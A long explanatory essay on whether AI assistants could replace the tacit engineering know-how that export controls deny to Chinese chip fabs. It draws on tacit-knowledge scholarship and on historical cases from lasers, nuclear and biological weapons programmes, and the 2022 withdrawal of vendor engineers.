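# Can AI assistants supply the tacit engineering know-how that technology controls try to withhold?

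## What technology controls withhold, and what tacit knowledge is

Technology controls are legal restrictions on passing goods, software, technical information or expert help to certain countries, firms or people. Governments have used them for decades against nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, and since October 2022 the United States has applied them broadly to advanced chipmaking in China. A chip factory, or fab, depends on machines from a small number of makers and on the engineers those makers send to install, tune and repair them. Much of what these engineers know is not written in any manual, so when a government keeps them away, the fab loses that knowledge as well as their labour. Whether AI assistants (language models that answer questions or carry out tasks) can replace that knowledge depends on what kind of knowledge it is.

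### The four things that controls deny

Most controls require the exporter to get a licence from the government, which may refuse it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs most of the system. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes rules that cover listed items, rules that cover named customers, and "catch-all" rules that cover any item if the exporter knows it will serve a weapons programme. Separate rules govern what "U.S. persons", a term that includes companies, may do anywhere in the world, even when no American item changes hands. In October 2022, BIS used these rules to restrict support for advanced chip production in China. CSET points out that this put such support on the same legal footing as help with a nuclear weapon or a missile.

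The rules deny four things, of which machines are the most visible. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, advanced chipmaking can depend on a few suppliers in countries such as the Netherlands and Japan for a single production step. Parts matter because machines wear out, and in a December 2024 rule BIS described "related parts and components", along with the machines themselves, as central to its policy on China. The rules also deny technical information. The US definition, reprinted in *Technology Definitions* by DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security office, covers the information necessary to install, maintain or repair an item, whether shared in a drawing or in conversation, and even what a visitor learns by looking.

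The fourth is expert help, which the law controls by restricting what people may do. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as it stood in August 2026, a US person needs a licence to service certain foreign-made chipmaking machines at Chinese-owned fabs that produce advanced chips, and officials start from a presumption of denial. The rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries, so it mainly affects American companies and Americans whose employers are based elsewhere. The European Union has a category of "technical assistance" that covers repairs, maintenance and the "transmission of working knowledge or skills". Suppliers need an authorisation in some cases, such as when the item is for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, according to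 EUR-Lex's summary of *dual use export controls*.

The line between information and help is not sharp, since an engineer who talks a customer through a repair by telephone provides both. The controls also leave some channels open. The American chip rule does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed the training of Chinese staff among the channels that remained open. An AI assistant cannot directly supply a machine or a spare part, but it might supply information and some of the help an expert would give.

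### Fabs, recipes and yield

A fab builds chips on silicon discs called wafers, in hundreds of steps that deposit, pattern, etch and clean thin layers. Each step has a process recipe, a file containing all the machine settings. Anyone who has the file can copy it, but may not get the same result, because two machines of the same model differ slightly and each drifts as its parts age. Engineers therefore keep adjusting the settings, and judge the outcome largely by yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

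The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. If there are D defects per unit of area on average, a chip of area A collects A × D of them on average. The probability that it collects none at all is then

Y = exp(−A × D)

which is the yield. The table gives the result for a small chip and for a large one of the kind that AI data centres use.

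| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | about 90% | about 61% |
| 6 cm² | about 55% | about 5% |

Yield falls exponentially with the product of chip area and defect density, so the same lapse in tuning reduces the yield of a large chip far more than that of a small one. When defect density rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cm², each working small chip takes about one and a half times as many wafers to produce, and each working large chip about eleven times as many. A 300 millimetre wafer has room for roughly 90 chips of 6 cm². About 50 of them work at 0.1 defects per cm², and four or five at 0.5.

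The model somewhat underestimates yields for large chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so some chips get several and others get none, and designers can also switch off a faulty region and sell the rest of the chip. With moderate clustering (a parameter of 3 in the standard refinement of the formula), the 5% yield rises to about 12.5%, which is still less than a quarter of what the better-tuned fab gets.

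The underlying errors are small. If 500 steps contribute equally to the total, a density of 0.1 means that each step causes about one fatal defect per seven wafers, while 0.5 means about five per seven wafers. No single wafer will reveal the difference at a given step, so someone has to suspect the right machine and know what to check. That skill is a good part of what a fab wants from a vendor engineer.

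### Tacit knowledge and whether a model could hold it

Know-how is the practical ability to make a technology work, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Codified knowledge is what papers, manuals, drawings, code or data record. Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others, yet usually cannot say how.

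The slogan is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work in this tradition, asks whether Polanyi's "cannot" means that we cannot put everything into words at one time, or that some of it could never be put into words at all. The difference matters here because a model that learns from text could eventually absorb the first kind of knowledge but not the second. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied how scientists pass on skills since the early 1970s, dealt with the ambiguity by dividing the concept. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, and stresses that real skills usually mix all three.

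Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because somebody is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins's standard case is an early type of gas laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and their lasers failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and their lasers might work. This position shortened the connecting lead, which kept its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes of current) low, but builders could follow the habit without understanding the reason, which physicists spelled out later.

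A text-based assistant could in principle hold all knowledge of this sort, since words can express it, but somebody has to write it down first in a place the model can reach. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe a steady lag in which a new practice spreads by talk inside a small group and is explained in print later, when the group has moved on to things that nobody has written up. If they are right, a model trained on public text should be most useful for machines that engineers have discussed in print for twenty years and least useful for the newest ones, which controls mainly protect.

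There may be a way round the lag, because experts leave records of what they do as well as what they say. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a model written exchanges between pupils and mathematics tutors and had it infer the steps behind the expert replies. The model's account helped novices more than the one expert tutors had given in interviews. But tutoring exchanges are already text, while repairing a vacuum chamber leaves a much less complete record.

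Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing, in which the rider corrects a given lean by steering into a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed. No one rides by applying this formula, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, and he concludes that somatic knowledge, like relational knowledge, can in principle be explained. An assistant could supply the formula, but a technician would still have to practise until the movement came right, or someone would have to build a machine to perform it. Fabs have automated most wafer handling, which reduces the share of the work that depends on physical skill, but a person still has to open a faulty machine, clean it and align the parts that go back in.

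*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins's reasoning confuses the knowledge with the thing known, because whether a robot can type tells us about the task of typing and nothing about how a skilled typist knows where the keys are. The objection has force as philosophy, but it hardly matters for a technology control. The government wants to prevent a working production line, and a line that runs without anyone's tacit knowledge defeats that purpose just as well.

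Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by living or working in that community. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baking, but judging how imperfect a loaf may be depends on standards that bakers and customers share and keep revising. Collins argues that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that small steps from present knowledge will not be enough. In a fab, the likely equivalents are judgements about which deviations to tolerate and which alarms justify stopping the line.

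Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, maintains that in some senses "language contains practice": a person who becomes fluent enough in a group's way of talking can pass for a member under questioning, even without having done the work. He denies that a model can therefore pick up such judgement by absorbing text in bulk, because learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society and then entering one of its specialist groups. Collins and Thorne support the denial with a case from physics. When Collins showed a professionally written but unorthodox paper to specialists in gravitational waves, they set it aside, almost entirely because of things they had learned in conversation with colleagues. Models do not take part in those conversations, and a more powerful reasoner would not either, so this part of the argument does not depend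 on models being weak. Collins and Thorne concede that a model able to handle speech could one day join the experts and learn as Collins did in his 45 years with the physicists, although it would still lack their earlier training in physics as a whole.

The argument is weaker for chipmaking, because a Chinese fab's own engineers form a community with sound judgement, and the fab does not need the vendor's community as well. An assistant that lacks collective knowledge may still be very useful to engineers who have it.

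Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" differently, and their results do not settle this question. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, which concerns the internal structure that produces a system's answers. A model could meet that definition and still have no information about how a particular etching machine fails.

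### What an assistant draws on, and what uplift measures

AI assistants can draw on more than the mostly public text they were trained on, which is the usual focus of discussions about what models can learn from text. Users can give them documents that were never public, such as a fab's own manuals and maintenance logs. Many current models also accept images, and with suitable software they can analyse sensor logs, which record pressure, temperature and other readings as a machine runs. Assistants can also use tools to search a database, run a statistical analysis or, if their operators allow it, send commands to an instrument. Each of these abilities makes an assistant less like the one Collins and Thorne consider, a system that only reads published text. Private logs can contain relational knowledge that nobody has summarised, but they do not contain what the vendor learned at other customers'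 fabs unless the vendor shared it.

The usual measure of how much AI assistants help is uplift, meaning how much better people do with an assistant than with the other help they would have had. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of the word in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Knowledge-based uplift improves what a person can describe, such as a plan or written procedure. "Real uplift" raises practical skill enough for an untrained person to carry out a complex task competently. The two can differ widely because, as the team stresses, skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge in laboratory biology. A high score on written questions about a procedure is therefore weak evidence that someone could perform it.

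An uplift figure depends on the comparison group. Suppose that 60 of 100 people complete a task with an assistant. If 55 of another 100 complete it with an ordinary internet search, the assistant has added five percentage points. If only 10 do, it has added fifty. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave their comparison group internet access for this reason. They also warn that if most people can complete a task without the assistant, a trial cannot detect uplift even if it exists.

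The same reasoning applies to a fab, with yield as the score. If engineers working with an assistant cut the defect density from 0.5 to 0.4 per square centimetre, then by the simple formula the yield of a 6 cm² chip rises from about 5% to about 9%, which is over 80% more working chips from the same wafers. But a fab that loses its vendor engineers still has its own staff and whatever manuals they kept, and it may hire people who once worked for the vendor. If they would have reached 0.42 without the assistant, yield would have been about 8% anyway, and the assistant's uplift is about 13% more working chips, rather than over 80%.

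## 1958 to 2021: Evidence that know-how travels with people

Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) made tacit knowledge a subject for philosophers. For more than a decade the idea rested mainly on everyday examples, and few people used it to study how a working technology spreads. In the 1970s a British sociologist followed a new laser from laboratory to laboratory, while a committee of American executives and officials advised the Pentagon on exports to the Soviet bloc. They reached much the same view, that technology moves best when people who have mastered it work closely with people who want it. Other scholars later extended the claim to nuclear and biological weapons, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

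### A laser that nobody built from the literature

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when no one else had got much beyond half an atmosphere. It became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The laboratory had had one running since 1968 but had kept it classified. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

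Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique originated. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. People often visited, went home, failed, and came back with more questions. A British defence laboratory, which he calls Grimbledon, was well ahead and became the main source for the universities, which were too wary of each other to share much. Another British group, which had entered the field too late for the sample, built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, but could not make it run and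 gave up.

Some omissions from the published papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove their own success but too little for other people to repeat it. Hosts similarly answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which withholds information effectively when the visitor does not know what to ask.

Other gaps were accidental, because the builders did not know which features mattered. The position of the capacitor, described earlier, was one example, and the electrodes of one model were another. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the job impossible and lost, by Collins's estimate, perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an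 American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The equations were correct but did not show how much error the laser would tolerate.

Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser. Two of Collins's respondents described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Two anecdotes are thin evidence, but an AI assistant is in much the same position, since it can know the particulars but has never built a laser.

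Collins names several limits of his study. The set was small, and he chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. He accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything, and Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. The literature was also improving. By the time he wrote, one journal article offered scale drawings, instructions for making a special cutting tool and lists of manufacturers' part numbers. The American group that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed its plans as a result. Two Canadian firms had also begun to manufacture the laser, and one British laboratory bought one after its own attempt failed.

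### What visits to Moscow settled

The second case turns on a number that Western physicists had trouble believing. For about 20 years a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, go on for a remarkably long time. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its amplitude after t seconds is

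A(t) = A₀ × exp(−π f t / Q)

so a higher Q means a slower decay. The Moscow figure was 4 × 10⁸, and nobody elsewhere had got beyond about 5 × 10⁷. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small samples, the Moscow figure means that the amplitude takes about 53 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting value. The best Western figure gives less than seven minutes. The difference mattered to the designers of gravitational-wave detectors, who wanted mirrors made of the quietest material available.

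*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) followed a Glasgow group as it tried to match Russian measurements of the Q of sapphire. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards one of the Russians spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Scots were convinced that the Russian results were right because they had seen how carefully he worked. He left a crystal behind. They spent three weeks on it, tried 20 ways of hanging it and reached only 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in a search for paranormal effects such a sequence would almost count as disproof, but the Glasgow group carried on. In June 1999 the Russian returned with another crystal, and after a week with some 90 hours in the laboratory they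 measured a Q above 10⁸. A sample of American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, which was evidence against the suspicion that Moscow had special crystals. One of the Scots later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The method is to hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and watch the vibration die away. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining gas makes the reading too low. The Russian used fine silk thread where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, hung the crystal much closer to the clamp, and greased the thread, sometimes by drawing it across the bridge of his nose. He pumped out the chamber for half as long, which made each trial run slightly worse but allowed many more of them. Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group mentioned pork fat as a grease, and a diagram in it showed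 a very short suspension, though a reader could easily have thought the drawing was simplified. The leader of the Glasgow group said that they learned patience above all. They had tended to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, whereas the Russian would vary the set-up for days before he believed it.

There were other routes besides visits. Collins notes that an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication that July, using tungsten wire. He also thought authors could easily put part of the missing knowledge on paper by stating how many attempts a result had taken and how many it still took.

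A visit therefore gives a learner both the technique and the confidence that further effort is worthwhile. A technology control can withhold the technique but does little to reduce the confidence. Engineers at a Chinese fab know that advanced chips can be made, because they can buy and examine them.

### The Bucy report and the law of 1979

In 1976 the Pentagon published *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, the report of a task force from its advisory panel, the Defense Science Board. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force. The report drew on four groups of executives and officials, who studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices. The last group included Gordon Moore of Intel. All four groups concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", was the most important thing to protect.

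American officials at the time reviewed long lists of products and relied on buyers' statements about how they would use them. The task force thought nearly the reverse was needed. In its view, the government could let most products go, because a country that took a finished product apart would rarely learn how the maker had produced it. Know-how needed stricter control, because no one could recall it once it was released, and a promise to use it only for civilian purposes gave little protection.

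The task force then ranked 17 channels by how well they transferred technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked first. Licences with extensive teaching were next, followed by joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and training. Commercial literature and trade exhibits came last. Process equipment ranked sixth when the seller supplied know-how with it and eleventh otherwise.

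The task force's explanation was that active channels involve repetition. The receiver asks for something specific, applies it, runs into new difficulties and asks again, usually for several years. A language model can at least answer these follow-up questions when it knows the answers, which a manual cannot do. The task force added that even an active channel works only if the receiver has a clear goal, competent people and an industry able to supply parts and instruments.

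The compilers admitted that their ranking was "obviously arbitrary", and several of them worked for companies that would gain from lighter controls on products. They also ranked engineering documents and technical data seventh, one place above consulting, which complicates the idea that know-how travels only with people. Still, the four groups agreed closely, and their account of chipmaking has lasted. They described manufacturing know-how as "uniquely central" to that industry, whereas in jet engines the critical know-how was in design and development. They also singled out "keystone" equipment, the one special machine needed to complete a production line of general-purpose tools.

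Congress adopted much of this in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It required the Secretary of Defense to list militarily critical technologies, with primary emphasis on "arrays of design and manufacturing know-how", keystone equipment, and goods that came with sophisticated know-how for operating or maintaining them. These categories match Bucy's three almost word for word. As later amended, the Act also followed the other half of his advice by requiring officials to ease controls on products as they tightened those on the underlying technology.

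The Pentagon drew up the first version of the list in 1980 and long kept its contents secret. When it released a public version in 1984, an accompanying memorandum conceded that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list, according to the news report *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*. By then the Soviet Union had already obtained much Western technology. An information pack from the Congressional Research Service (1982) listed "complete industrial processes and equipment" for microelectronics among its gains, the kind of transfer Bucy most wanted to stop.

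Auditors reported in GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) that nobody had updated 9 of the list's 20 sections for ten years, although technologies such as communications had changed a great deal. More than a third of the officials who were meant to check new entries felt that they lacked the expertise, a quarter did not check them at all, and the Pentagon counted silence as approval. Export officials found the list too broad and too old to use, and the Air Force had told its staff in 1996 to ignore it. The Pentagon responded with more money and new rules, then cut the budget in 2011 and stopped the updates. According to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), licensing officials consulted their own network of experts instead, because they trusted it more to be current. The written list of critical know-how had gone out of date, much as Collins found that journal articles did.

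Bucy's principle fared better than the list. Current US rules on technical information, and on what US persons may do at Chinese fabs, apply directly to the active channels he ranked highest.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the argument to nuclear weapons in the *American Journal of Sociology*. In a passage reprinted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they stressed that documents and computer files cannot effectively store tacit knowledge, which lasts only as long as the people who have it and the people they train. If designing a nuclear weapon requires such knowledge, and if all designers stop work for a generation, some of the ability to design weapons disappears. A government that wanted them again would have to reinvent them to some degree, even if it still had the old files. MacKenzie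 and Spinardi called this "uninvention" in a qualified sense, since the physics would remain in print and everyone would still know that a bomb is possible.

Part of their evidence came from the first bomb programme. In a summary for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. More evidence came from interviews with American designers, who described their computer programs as simplifications and said that it took years beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the results.

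The remaining evidence concerned later bomb programmes. If building a bomb were mainly a matter of information, countries that came after the United States should have built one faster, because they knew that it could be done and roughly how. The table gives approximate intervals, and historians disagree about some of the starting dates.

| Country | Full-scale start or decision | First test | Interval |
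|---|---|---|---|
| United States | mid-1942 | July 1945 | about 3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | nearly 6 years |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | about 5 years |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | nearly 10 years |

None of the four was as fast as the Americans. The Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still had to check it by calculation and experiment. The British were slower even though they had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos.

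These figures are weak evidence on their own. The intervals include the time needed to build plants for plutonium or enriched uranium, which took up much of the effort in every country, and no later country could spend as heavily as the United States had in wartime. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes what a country needs besides know-how, from enriched uranium or plutonium to institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A shortage of any of these would delay a first test, whatever the designers knew.

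An American experiment also points the other way. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to secret material to design a bomb from published literature. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment did not test the engineering that had surprised Wigner's colleagues, but it suggests that the need for tacit knowledge hinders manufacture more than design.

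Ritchie (2023) applies the idea to disarmament in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several processes that would make it hard for a country to rebuild its arsenal.

### Biological weapons and the plant at Stepnogorsk

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argue that know-how has been the main obstacle to biological weapons, even though these weapons need no rare material or giant industrial plant. Part of their argument is that intelligence analysts counted the equipment, cultures and scientific papers within a country's reach and wrongly inferred a weapon from them. According to the summary that opens ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, a scholarly discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, it may be fairly easy to "pick your poison", but turning it into a weapon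 has proved far more difficult than most people understand.

Her explanation concerns organisation as much as individual skill. People pass on tacit knowledge when they work in the same place for a long time and can talk freely about what went wrong. Secret weapons programmes tend to make this difficult because managers divide the work so that no group sees the whole, political leaders interfere or demand quick results, and specialists leave or fall out of favour. A covert programme can therefore obstruct its own learning even when no foreign government is trying to stop it.

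In the best-documented case, scientists at a Russian institute developed an anthrax weapon, and the Soviet authorities sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the plant received extensive protocols and samples of the agent, but its staff could not produce the weapon until the original developers came to work with them on site. The same happened when another plant took over production of the Soviet smallpox weapon. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which examines a former production facility in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that making a mass-casualty weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

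The Stepnogorsk case removes an explanation that weakens the laser study, that people deliberately withheld what they knew. In the laser study, the Canadians had commercial reasons to hold details back, and British scientists were guarding their own research. The developers and producers in the Stepnogorsk case served one state that wanted them to succeed. The producers had the documents and the samples, but these were not enough, and production followed after the developers came.

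The evidence from bioweapons programs applies only partly to chipmaking. A fab that has lost its vendor engineers is in much the same position as the Stepnogorsk staff, with a machine and a manual but without the people who made them work elsewhere. But a chip company does not have to work in secret. It can advertise for experienced staff, run thousands of wafers and discuss its failures openly within the firm, so many of the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes do not apply.

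### The Khan network and programmes that managed alone

The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who died in 2021, supports the idea that know-how travels with people more than it contradicts it. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, the European company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers, and soon took charge of the country's enrichment programme, which was producing weapons-grade uranium within about a decade. His theft is often taken as proof that blueprints are enough, but he had also spent more than three years among people who understood the machines.

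The network he built afterwards is a better test. From the late 1980s it sold centrifuge drawings and parts, along with some training, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya received large quantities of components and a weapon design. When it gave up the programme in December 2003, inspectors found only a few small groups of centrifuges installed, much of the equipment still in crates, and no sign of work on the design. This was partly because Western governments had intercepted a shipment that autumn. Iran bought its first drawings and sample parts in 1987 and began enriching uranium at its pilot plant at Natanz in 2006, after long interruptions, some of them political. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. Broadly similar packages had produced almost nothing in one country and an industrial plant in another. Bucy's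 conditions account for much of the difference, since North Korea and Iran had engineers and workshops able to learn from the parts, while Libya had very few.

China's nuclear program is close to a natural experiment in what happens when foreign experts leave. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb, but it refused to supply a prototype in June 1959 and recalled its advisers in the summer of 1960. China tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over four years after the advisers left, and a hydrogen bomb less than three years after that. It did not start from nothing, because Soviet specialists had already trained Chinese staff and delivered equipment. Chinese chip fabs had a similar head start, because foreign engineers had worked in them for many years before the controls of 2022.

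Other countries needed even less help. South African engineers built six bombs with uranium enriched by a process they had largely developed themselves. R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear engineering, reviewed centrifuge work in 20 countries for the journal *International Security* in 2014 and argued that small teams with modest resources had repeatedly built basic machines without much foreign assistance. If he is right, the need for know-how becomes a weaker barrier as a technology ages. Building a 1960s centrifuge had become an ordinary engineering project for a competent country, though not a quick one.

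### The deskilling objection

Other critics accept that tacit knowledge once mattered but argue that its importance is falling. The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* describes a dispute over whether outsiders could recreate dangerous viruses from synthetic DNA. Sceptics say this requires years of laboratory experience. Their opponents reply that genome synthesis, like other techniques, is going through "de-skilling", in which users gradually need less tacit knowledge.

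Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, take a moderate position. They consider tacit knowledge hard to define and say it has often been neglected in security debates. They argue that changes in science, especially in information and communications technology, have partly eroded some aspects of it. Scientists can now watch a technique on video, question strangers who have mastered it, or join a training course on the other side of the world. Commercial kits and contract services remove steps that a laboratory once had to learn by practice.

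Collins had described much of the mechanism in his sapphire paper. Procedures that are hard because they depend on tacit knowledge become routine as people meet and notice what had seemed too obvious to mention, as science explains why a habit works, as more people in the field learn the skill, and finally as someone builds the procedure into a device. He thought the sapphire measurement was already on its way to this "turnkey" stage. On this view, tacit knowledge is a barrier to using each new technique, but the barrier weakens as the technique ages.

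Defenders of the tacit-knowledge thesis answer that a kit makes one step easier, but the work still requires other skills, such as choosing the right approach, fitting the steps together and working out why the result is wrong. That seems right for new work, since science keeps producing procedures that nobody has yet packaged as kits. It is less convincing for an old procedure that a novice only needs to repeat. The dispute went on for years with very little data on either side, until randomised trials of novices in laboratories began to provide some in the 2020s.

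Bucy wanted the government to worry less about products because the know-how stayed with the people who made them. That reasoning is weaker when a manufacturer builds the know-how into the machine, as with equipment that calibrates itself. The customer then needs fewer visits from the manufacturer's engineers, and controlling the machine and its software becomes more important. An AI assistant trained on a vendor's service records would be this kind of product, since it would supply some of the know-how that engineers used to bring in person.

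### Delay or prevention

In these cases, withholding know-how delayed determined governments but rarely stopped them. China had a bomb within about four years of losing its advisers. Iran took nearly two decades to enrich uranium, though a lack of know-how was only one of several reasons. The clearest failures were recipients with a weak technical base, such as Libya, and small groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had money and trained scientists but caused no known deaths with the biological agents it tried to use in the 1990s. Known cases tend to understate how often a lack of know-how ended a project or discouraged anyone from starting one, because programmes that fail early leave few records. Governments also give up for political reasons, which makes the effect of withholding know-how harder to judge.

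The Bucy task force expected controls to cause no more than delay. It defined their purpose as protecting "lead time", the number of years by which the United States was ahead, and held that a country on the same path of gradual improvement would narrow the gap with or without controls. Eleven years later, a National Academy of Sciences committee put the Western lead over the Soviet Union at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The committee cited Defense Department studies estimating that controls denied the Soviet armed forces savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year. The department had an interest in a large figure, and no one could observe what the Soviet Union would have done without controls.

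A delay matters more when the technology keeps advancing. A country that builds its first nuclear weapon four years late still has the weapon. In chipmaking, the leading firms introduce a new generation of processes every two or three years, so a fab that masters each generation four years late stays one or two generations behind, although it makes working chips throughout. The task force had likewise concluded that controls slow the flow of know-how most effectively in technologies that are changing fast.

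## 2022 to 2026: Vendor engineers leave Chinese chip factories

In October 2022, American engineers who maintained the machines in Chinese chip factories withdrew within days of a new US rule. Soviet advisers had similarly left China in 1960, taking much of their knowledge of bomb-making with them. The parallel is loose, since the chip factories kept their equipment and could still call on Dutch and Japanese vendors. The factories' response shows how far a manufacturer can manage without some of its vendors. Their methods did not depend on AI, so an AI assistant's uplift is whatever it adds to those methods.

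### The rule of October 2022

BIS announced the rule on 7 October, and the part that restricts people took effect on 12 October. The law firm Covington (2022) explained that a "US person" is an American company or one of its foreign branches, an American citizen or green-card holder anywhere, or anyone who is in the United States. US persons now needed a licence to deliver or service equipment at a Chinese fab that they knew made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant the generation that the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres (nm) or any later one. Flash memory, which stores files, counted as advanced if it had 128 or more layers. DRAM, a computer's working memory, counted if half the spacing between its lines was 18 nm or less.

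A companion provision required a licence for American goods, software and technical information bound for the same fabs, including parts and manuals for American machines. The rule on people extended the controls to equipment that American law did not otherwise cover. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on wafers with light. ASML employees who were American citizens could no longer repair the company's Dutch machines at advanced Chinese fabs, even with Dutch parts.

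For a broad class of chipmaking equipment, Americans also needed a licence if they did not know whether a fab made advanced chips. The presumption of denial did not cover fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or partner countries. On 28 October, BIS published its first answers to common questions, which the National Law Review summarised. BIS confirmed that the rule covered people who authorise a delivery, make it or service the equipment, but not clerical staff. BIS also treated each building on a company's site as a separate facility, so an older production line in the building next to an advanced line could fall outside the rule.

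BIS revised these rules in October 2023. According to Covington (2023), the revision counted installation as a form of servicing. BIS also answered public comments on the first version in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It had based that version on the legal ground that helping an advanced Chinese fab might count as support for weapons of mass destruction, and one commenter pointed out that no ally had told its own citizens this. BIS replied by citing its revisions, which introduced the exemption for individual Americans mentioned earlier. From November 2023, therefore, the rule no longer stopped an American at ASML from visiting a Chinese customer.

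### The withdrawal

The most prominent customer to lose its vendors was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips. Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory* reported that three American toolmakers had started pulling out their employees or were preparing to. Lam Research makes etching machines, Applied Materials is strong in machines that deposit thin layers, and KLA makes the inspection machines that find defects. KLA's departure mattered because a fab starts with inspection results when it traces a fall in yield.

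ASML was more cautious than the rule required. *ASML, Lam Research rush to pull US engineers out of China* (Pan, Cao and Qu) described a memo in which ASML told its American staff, including green-card holders, not to serve any customer in China, directly or indirectly, until further notice. The company was "still actively assessing which particular fabs are affected". In the same month, the Chinese toolmaker Naura took its American employees off development work. This may also have been more than was necessary, because BIS said in its answers of 28 October that the rule did not cover development work with no direct link to supplying or servicing machines at advanced fabs.

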